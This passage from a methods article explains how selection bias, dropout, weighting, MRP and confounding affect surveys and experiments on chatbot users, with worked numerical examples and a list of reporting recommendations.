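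Participants first answered questions about themselves, including their education, their experience with chatbots and their trust in them. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three tasks about a German law on renewable energy. The control group wrote their opinion of the law. The search group looked it up online and submitted links to what they found. The AI group followed a link to Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, asked it about the law and pasted the address of the conversation into the survey.

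Ulloa and colleagues counted people as avoiding the task if they left the survey at that point, submitted something unrelated or, in the search and AI groups, provided no valid link.

| Task | People assigned | Avoided the task | Had used a chatbot before, everyone assigned | Had used a chatbot before, those who did the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 458 | 16.8% | 41.9% | 41.7% |
| Web search | 444 | 30.9% | 43.9% | 51.1% |
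| AI chatbot | 734 | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |

Random assignment gave each group about the same share of people who had used a chatbot. By the end, the AI group had lost most of its inexperienced members, and 57.5 percent of those who remained had used a chatbot, compared with 30.2 percent of the people who avoided the AI task.

Education had a similar effect. Among the least educated people in the AI group, about 74 percent avoided the task, or 61 of 82. The same group shrank at several stages:

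- 18.9 percent of the German population had this level of education.
- 11.7 percent of the people who entered the experiment did.
- 11.2 percent of those assigned to use the chatbot did.
- 5.8 percent of those who did the AI task did.

One in 17 people who completed the questionnaire came from a group that makes up nearly one in five Germans. The panel accounted for part of this gap and the chatbot task for the rest.

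These dropouts can make a study show an effect that does not exist. Before the task, the people who went on to use the chatbot had an average trust score of 3.8, compared with 3.1 for those who avoided it. In the control group, people who completed their task averaged 3.4. If the researchers had asked about trust only afterwards, and the task had changed nobody's mind, they would have found 3.8 in the AI group and 3.4 in the control group, and might have concluded that using a chatbot makes people trust it more. Anxiety about AI was almost the same among people who did the AI task and people who avoided it (3.6 and 3.7), so a study of anxiety would have been much less biased.

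It is less clear why people left. Ulloa and colleagues interpret the high avoidance as reluctance to use AI, because the chatbot task had fewer steps than the search task and came with illustrated instructions. Participants also gave up a payment by leaving. But only 37 of the 1,636 had used Perplexity before, and people in the AI group could not continue the survey without pasting in a link. The researchers did not ask how difficult people found the tasks. People who avoided the search task were also less likely to have used a chatbot than those who did it, so part of the pattern reflects a general reluctance to do unfamiliar things online.

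Lack of experience with chatbots explains only some of the education gap. Education still predicted who avoided the AI task after Ulloa and colleagues accounted for age, gender, earlier chatbot use and attitudes to the technology. Older people and women were also more likely to avoid it. An analysis of only the people who finished will therefore include too few older, less educated and inexperienced participants.

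Avoidance is probably lower now that more people are familiar with chatbots. The experiment took place less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when most participants had never used one. Avoidance could be higher among people outside online panels, because panel members are used to unfamiliar tasks and take part for money.

Ulloa and colleagues could describe the people who left because they had already collected information about them. Researchers seldom know anything about people who see a study's title and decide not to open it. The American study on Prolific recorded 63 participants who did not use generative AI, but not how many others saw the words "Generative AI" and chose a different study.

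## How to generalise from a sample of users

Researchers can rarely learn much about people who skipped their study, but they can often work out how much their absence matters. That depends on which population the researchers want to describe and how the missing people would have differed from the participants.

### Whom the result describes

In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 20 percent of chatbot users, and 10 percent of all adults, used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Researchers who recruit users could want to estimate either number. They could also want to estimate the share among daily users, or among people who will use chatbots in a few years, but Pew's results include no figure for those groups.

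If 10 percent of adults seek emotional support from chatbots and 24 percent use chatbots daily, then at most 10 of every 24 daily users, or about 42 percent, seek emotional support from them.

The share of future users who seek emotional support from chatbots depends on who joins. A fifth of non-users told Pew they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If they all did, and were half as likely as current users to seek emotional support, the rate among users would fall from 20 to about 18 percent, even if current users kept the same habits.

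All adults are the wrong target population for some questions, such as how carefully people check a chatbot's answers, because people who have never used one have no answers to check. To learn how non-users would behave, a researcher has to offer them a chatbot, and many will decline to use it.

### Two sources of error

Once the target is clear, a formula shows how far a sample's average can miss it. Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman (2021), in *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data*, derive one that splits the error in two. Written with shares instead of head counts, it is:

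error = Σ (q − p) × t + Σ q × (m − t)

The sign Σ means "add up over all groups", for example over four age groups. The letters stand for four numbers that each group has:

- p is the group's share of the target population.
- q is its share of the sample, after any weighting.
- t is the true average in the group, such as the share of all users under 30 who seek emotional support.
- m is the average among the members of the group who took part.

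The sum on the left is the composition error, which arises when the sample has the wrong mix of groups. Weighting can remove it by making q equal to p. The sum on the right is the within-group error, which arises when participants differ from the rest of their group. Weighting on age cannot remove this error because it doesn't change m.

Some within-group error is due to chance and shrinks as the sample grows. The rest comes from how people were recruited, and recruiting more people the same way does not reduce it.

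Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the within-group error is zero on average, so that the people who answer are like a random draw from their group. They say this is plausible only if the groups are narrow and the traits that define them predict both who takes part and what they answer. Age and education do not do this well for AI use. In the American worker survey, adding demographic traits explained only 1.5 points more of the variation than the task alone.

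Mercer, Kreuter and colleagues (2017), in *Theory and practice in non-probability surveys*, borrow the same logic from research on cause and effect. Mercer (2017), in *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling*, gives three conditions for avoiding selection bias: the sample has the right mix of people (composition), the researchers have measured every trait related to both taking part and the answer (exchangeability), and no distinctive kind of person is missing (positivity). Mercer adds that demographics "are probably not enough".

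### What weighting recovers

*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for calculating the size of both errors. The table uses an invented sample of 400 users, most of them young.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Adults who use them for emotional support | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
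| Users who use them for emotional support | 30% | 21% | 10% | 9% |
| Share of all chatbot users | 27% | 41% | 21% | 11% |
| Share of the invented sample | 60% | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| Weight for each participant | 0.45 | 1.37 | 2.63 | 5.50 |

The third row is the second divided by the first. For ages 30 to 49 the result is 21 percent, whereas the rounded "one in ten" in Pew's summary implies 16 percent. The figures for older users are rough, since rounding alone could put the rate for ages 65 and over anywhere from 6 to 11 percent.

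Combining the third and fourth rows gives 20 percent for all users, which matches Pew's published figure. The next table shows the figures different samples would produce.

| Sample | Unweighted | Weighted by age |
|---|---|---|
| Only students, who answer like other users under 30 | 30% | 30% |
| The invented sample, typical within each age group | 26% | 20% |
| The same, but 40% of its young users seek support | 31% | 22% |
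| The same, but every age group's rate is 5 points too low | 21% | 15% |

A study of students would overstate the rate among all users by half and the rate among all adults threefold. Weighting by age cannot correct this, because everyone in the sample is in the same age group.

In the second row, the only problem is the sample's composition, and weighting corrects it completely. In the third row, the young participants differ from other young users, perhaps because they all came from one university. Weighting also helps here because it counts them less, but the result is still more than 2 points too high.

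The last row shows how weighting can make an estimate worse. The sample has too many young people, but participants' reluctance to admit to seeking emotional support cancels most of the resulting error. Correcting the age mix leaves the error from underreporting with nothing to offset it. This happens in practice too. Mercer cites a comparison of 17 online samples in which 12 had larger errors after weighting than before.

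Weighting a sample works better when it uses traits closely related to the behaviour under study. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users recruited mainly through Reddit forums on AI and productivity, found that 79.5 percent used AI chat daily, compared with 49 percent of users in Pew's survey. To generalise to American users, researchers could count each daily user as about 0.6 people and everyone else as about 2.5. This should help more than weighting on age, although people who discuss AI on Reddit and use it once a week may still differ from other weekly users.

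### What weighting costs

Kish's effective sample size, which Epoch AI uses for its margins of error, measures how much these weights reduce precision. The invented sample has 240 people with a weight of 0.45, 120 with 1.37, 32 with 2.63 and 8 with 5.50. Their weights add up to 400 and the squared weights to about 735, so the effective size is 400² ÷ 735, or about 218. The weighted survey is about as precise as a survey of 218 people with the right age mix, and the margin of error for a rate of 20 percent grows from about 4 points to about 5.

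Weighting is still worthwhile because it removes a composition error of nearly 6 points, but the weighted estimate depends heavily on a few people. The eight participants aged 65 and over are 2 percent of the sample and account for a third of the sum of squared weights. If one of them changes an answer from no to yes, the estimate rises by 1.4 points, compared with 0.1 points for a participant under 30.

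Researchers could merge the two oldest groups, which would raise the effective sample size to about 235. This would add little bias here because the two groups seek emotional support at nearly the same rate. Researchers can also cap extreme weights, as Gottfried and colleagues do by trimming the top and bottom 1 percent. Setting quotas before fieldwork is the best option. If the researchers recruit 108 people under 30, 164 in their thirties and forties, 84 aged 50 to 64 and 44 older people, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is the full 400.

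### Groups missing from the sample

A group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. If nobody from the group took part, its share of the sample is zero and the weight is undefined. The three older age groups make up 73 percent of American chatbot users, so a study of students provides no information about nearly three quarters of its target population. Based on the students' answers alone, the share of all users who seek emotional support could be anywhere from 8 percent, if no older users do, to 81 percent, if all of them do. Narrowing that range requires data on older users or an assumption about them.

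Post-stratification divides the population into every combination of chosen traits, such as women aged 30 to 49 with a degree, and weights each combination separately. As researchers add traits, more combinations have no respondents. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried the method on an October 2016 Pew poll of 2,062 people. When they used only education, all six levels had respondents. With eight traits there were 12,347 combinations, and those with any respondents covered less than a quarter of the population.

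Pollsters often use raking, which weights respondents so that the sample matches the population on each trait separately, but not necessarily on combinations of traits. A sample can therefore still be skewed after raking. In one hypothetical population, half the people are young, half are graduates, and the four combinations are equally common. A sample with 40 young graduates, 10 young non-graduates, 10 older graduates and 40 older non-graduates has the right totals for age and for education, so raking changes nothing. If 40 percent of young non-graduates seek emotional support from chatbots and 10 percent of everyone else does, the true rate is 17.5 percent, but the sample gives an estimate of 13 percent.

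Ben-Michael and colleagues studied a real case of this problem. Many state polls in 2016 did not adjust for the combination of race, education and region, and so misjudged white voters without a degree in the Midwest.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, usually shortened to MRP, uses a statistical model to fill in combinations that have few respondents or none. It works in three steps:

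1. The researchers fit a model that predicts the answer from people's traits. Where a combination has few respondents, the model moves its estimate toward those of similar people.
2. They use the model to predict the rate in every combination, including the empty ones.
3. They multiply each prediction by that combination's share of the population and add up the results.

If a survey included no women over 65 with a doctorate, for example, the model would estimate their rate from the patterns among women, older people and people with doctorates. That is reasonable if those patterns also hold for the missing group. The method cannot correct the study of students, because their answers contain no information about how use changes after 30.

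MRP had an early success with a very lopsided sample. Mercer describes a study in which Wang and colleagues interviewed 345,000 Xbox users before the 2012 presidential election. Ninety-three percent were men and about 1 percent were 65 or over, but the adjusted result was closer to the national vote than the average of the published polls. The sample was so large that it still included about 3,400 older people. The researchers also knew each person's party, which predicts a vote far better than age does, and they knew from a 2008 exit poll how common each party's supporters were.

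Surveys of AI use lack an equally good predictor whose distribution in the population is known. Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public* used multilevel regression and poststratification on a survey of 1,370 adults from November 2024, adjusting for age, sex, race, education, income, place and party. It estimated that 47 percent of American adults had ever used a large language model and 40 percent had used ChatGPT. Pew's figure for ChatGPT three months later was 34 percent.

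Part of the difference may arise because Pew still screened respondents with an awareness question at that time. Rethink Priorities suspects that its panels also contributed, because people who take online surveys may be readier to try new technology. Only 1.1 percent of its respondents went online less than several times a week, compared with about 6 percent of adults.

The researchers checked their method by estimating the president's approval rating, and their estimate was close to those of other polls. This is useful evidence about the sample's politics but weaker evidence about its technology habits, since a panel can have the right mix of voters and still contain too many people who like new software.

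They also tried ordinary weighting that accounted for internet and Reddit use, which lowered the estimate for use of any language model from 47 to 44 percent. But weighting without those two traits gave similarly low figures, so the drop probably came from the change of method. The 47 percent estimate is therefore uncertain by several points, and it describes late 2024.

### Comparing users with non-users

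Some studies recruit both users and non-users and compare them, but age can distort the comparison. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 48 percent of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 39 percent at ages 30 to 49, 38 percent at 50 to 64 and 35 percent at 65 and over. Young adults are also the most likely to use chatbots, so the age group that uses them most is the most pessimistic about AI.

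If users and non-users of the same age were equally pessimistic, about 41 percent of users would still expect a negative effect, compared with 38 to 39 percent of non-users, because users are younger. A reader who ignored age might wrongly conclude that using chatbots makes people slightly more worried about AI.

The distortion matters more when it hides part of a real difference. If users in every age group were 10 points less pessimistic than non-users of the same age, the overall gap would be only about 7 points. Statisticians call this confounding, and it occurs here because age is related to both chatbot use and pessimism. The usual remedy is to compare users and non-users within each age group, then average the differences, weighting each group by its share of the target population.

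Part of the age pattern in these answers arises because older people were more often unsure. Twenty-one percent of people aged 65 and over were not sure what effect AI would have on society, compared with 8 percent of those under 30. Excluding the "not sure" answers shrinks the gap in pessimism between the youngest and oldest adults from 13 points to about 8. Researchers who drop these answers will therefore need a different correction for age than those who keep them.

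Even among people of the same age, a difference in attitudes between users and non-users does not show that using a chatbot changed anyone's mind, because distrust keeps some people from using chatbots at all.

### Findings about earlier users

A finding about chatbot users in 2023 can be out of date because the mix of ages has changed, and so have the users within each age group. These changes correspond to the two errors in the formula.

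The change in age mix has little effect on the share of users who turn to chatbots for emotional support. If each age group behaved as it did in 2026, the age mix of 2023 ChatGPT users would give a rate of 22 percent, 2 points above the rate for today's users. Reweighting an old study to the new age profile would be easy but would change little.

The people within each group have changed much more. Pew's ChatGPT figures imply that roughly six in ten users in February 2026 had not yet tried it in July 2023 or were not yet adults then. Among users aged 65 and over, about four in five were newcomers. People who tried ChatGPT in its first months were probably more curious about technology than those who took it up after their employer installed it. Giving older participants in a 2023 study more weight cannot correct for that, because they were early users too.

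The chatbots have changed too. A study from 2023 measured how people reacted to the errors and abilities of the models available that year. Reweighting the sample cannot correct for this, so studies whose results depend on how well the chatbot works need to be repeated with a current chatbot.

### Whether effects carry over

Many researchers accept that their sample is unusual and argue that this does not matter, because they are testing cause and effect. If they randomly give some participants a chatbot and others none, the two groups are alike on average, and a difference in outcomes shows what the chatbot did. The argument is sound for the people in the study. Whether the effect is the same size elsewhere depends on a version of the formula for composition error:

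error in the average effect = Σ (q − p) × effect in the group

The result depends on the mix of people in the sample if the effect differs between groups, but not if it is the same in every group.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues tested this directly for education in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 through online panels and asked them to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss. Participants had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model in half of the design and no assistant in the other half. The researchers counted people as highly educated if they had completed more than half of a university or similar programme.

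The assistant raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations among less educated participants and by 0.834 among the more educated. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary.) If four-fifths of the target population were less educated, the average effect would be 1.16. In a sample with the proportions reversed, which is closer to what many online studies get, the average would be 0.92, about a fifth too low.

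Whether that error matters depends on the question. The chatbot helped both groups a great deal, so a sample of graduates would have been enough to show that it helps. But that sample would not have shown the study's main result, that the gap between the two groups fell from 0.548 standard deviations without the chatbot to 0.139 with it. The experiment's own sample was also limited, since nobody over 45 took part.

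A skewed sample can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Cruces and colleagues cite a trial by Otis and colleagues that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business assistant. The assistant had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, because entrepreneurs who were already doing well gained and those doing badly lost. A study of only the successful entrepreneurs would have concluded that the assistant raises profits.

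Studies differ even on which groups gain more. Cruces and colleagues cite three trials with 4,867 software developers in which the less experienced gained more from a coding assistant, and data on more than 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to the experienced. So a researcher correcting other studies cannot assume that the difference always runs in the same direction.

Effects can also depend on what people already think. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had some participants talk with a chatbot that openly argued against their position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations on average, with a shift of 0.42 among people who had supported the policy and 0.22 among those who had opposed it. The researchers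 made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than their main result. If the difference is real, a sample with too many supporters would overstate how persuasive the chatbot is.

The experiment also shows that a representative sample would not be enough. For eight weeks, other participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their position whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much. The subject never came up for 40 percent of them, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it. To estimate how chatbots affect public opinion, researchers need to know how often people have such conversations, as well as what happens when people are paid to have them.

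Trials that offer a chatbot without requiring its use face a similar problem. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a randomised trial with hospital patients, the treatment group could use a free chatbot before seeing a doctor. They used it before 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17.1 percent. Younger people, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it. The effect of offering the chatbot is an average over everyone in the treatment group, but the effect of using it comes from this minority. If the offer improved some outcome by 1 point on average, and did nothing for patients who ignored it, the improvement among users would be nearly 6 points. Patients in the other 83 percent of visits might not have gained as much if they had used it.

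Gottfried and colleagues' age figures suggest that experience with chatbots varies widely, so it is sensible to ask whether a trial's effects depend on how often participants already use AI. Researchers sometimes check for this in a way that cannot detect it. When *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised chatbots, added participants' usual frequency of AI use to its statistical models, its results hardly changed. Only four of 71 terms crossed any threshold of statistical significance, and no effect of the chatbot's design crossed the usual 5 percent line.

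That check addresses whether AI use outside the study confused the results, but not whether heavy and light users respond differently. If personalisation made heavy users 10 points more reliant on a chatbot and had no effect on light users, a trial with equal numbers of each would show an average effect of 5 points, with or without the extra variable. To detect the difference, researchers have to estimate the effect separately for each group, or include a term that lets the effect vary with frequency of use.

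Testing whether an effect differs between two groups of users takes a large sample. If the groups are the same size, the uncertainty in the difference between their effects is twice the uncertainty in the overall effect, so measuring the difference as precisely as the overall effect takes four times as many people. A trial with only eight participants aged 65 and over, as in the invented sample, would provide almost no evidence about whether older users react differently.

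A skewed sample is good evidence that an effect exists, and often of its direction, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be among other people. It can show who gains most only if it includes participants from every important group.

### What a study should report

Readers can judge how far a result generalises only if they know how people came to be in the sample. Epoch AI's documentation for its October 2026 poll is a good model. It gives the dates, the sample size, the way the panel recruits its members, which questions went only to employed people or recent users, how the wording differs from earlier polls, and the formulas for the weights and margins. It also includes a dated correction to the text. Its margins use a 90 percent confidence level, whereas Pew's use 95 percent, so a reader who compared the two without checking would overestimate the precision of Epoch AI's poll.

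A study that recruits chatbot users should report:

- the population it wants to describe, such as daily users in one country
- the fieldwork dates and the chatbots or models that participants used
- where the researchers found people, what the invitation told them about AI, and what they paid
- the exact question that decided who counted as a user
- how many people started, how many left and at which point, with their traits if known
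- the age, education, occupation and frequency of use of those who remained, next to the best available figures for the target
- the results before and after weighting, the traits used for the weights, and the effective sample size
- for an experiment, the effect in each main group and the number of people behind it.

Comparing a sample with outside figures is much easier if the study copies a question from a large survey. Pew's question on frequency suits studies of American users. Eight percent of users chose "almost constantly", 25 percent "several times a day", 16 percent "about once a day", 20 percent "several times a week" and 31 percent "less often". A researcher who asks the same question can see whether the sample contains too many heavy users, and can weight it to match Pew's figures. A study done a year after Pew's survey should look for a newer benchmark.

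Researchers should report the main facts about the sample and weighting together with the result. For the invented survey, they could write that of 400 American chatbot users from an online panel, 60 percent were under 30 and 26 percent sought emotional support from a chatbot. They would add that weighting to the age profile of users in February 2026 lowers the 26 percent to 20 percent, with an effective sample size of 218, and that the weights do not correct for panel members using AI more than other people their age.
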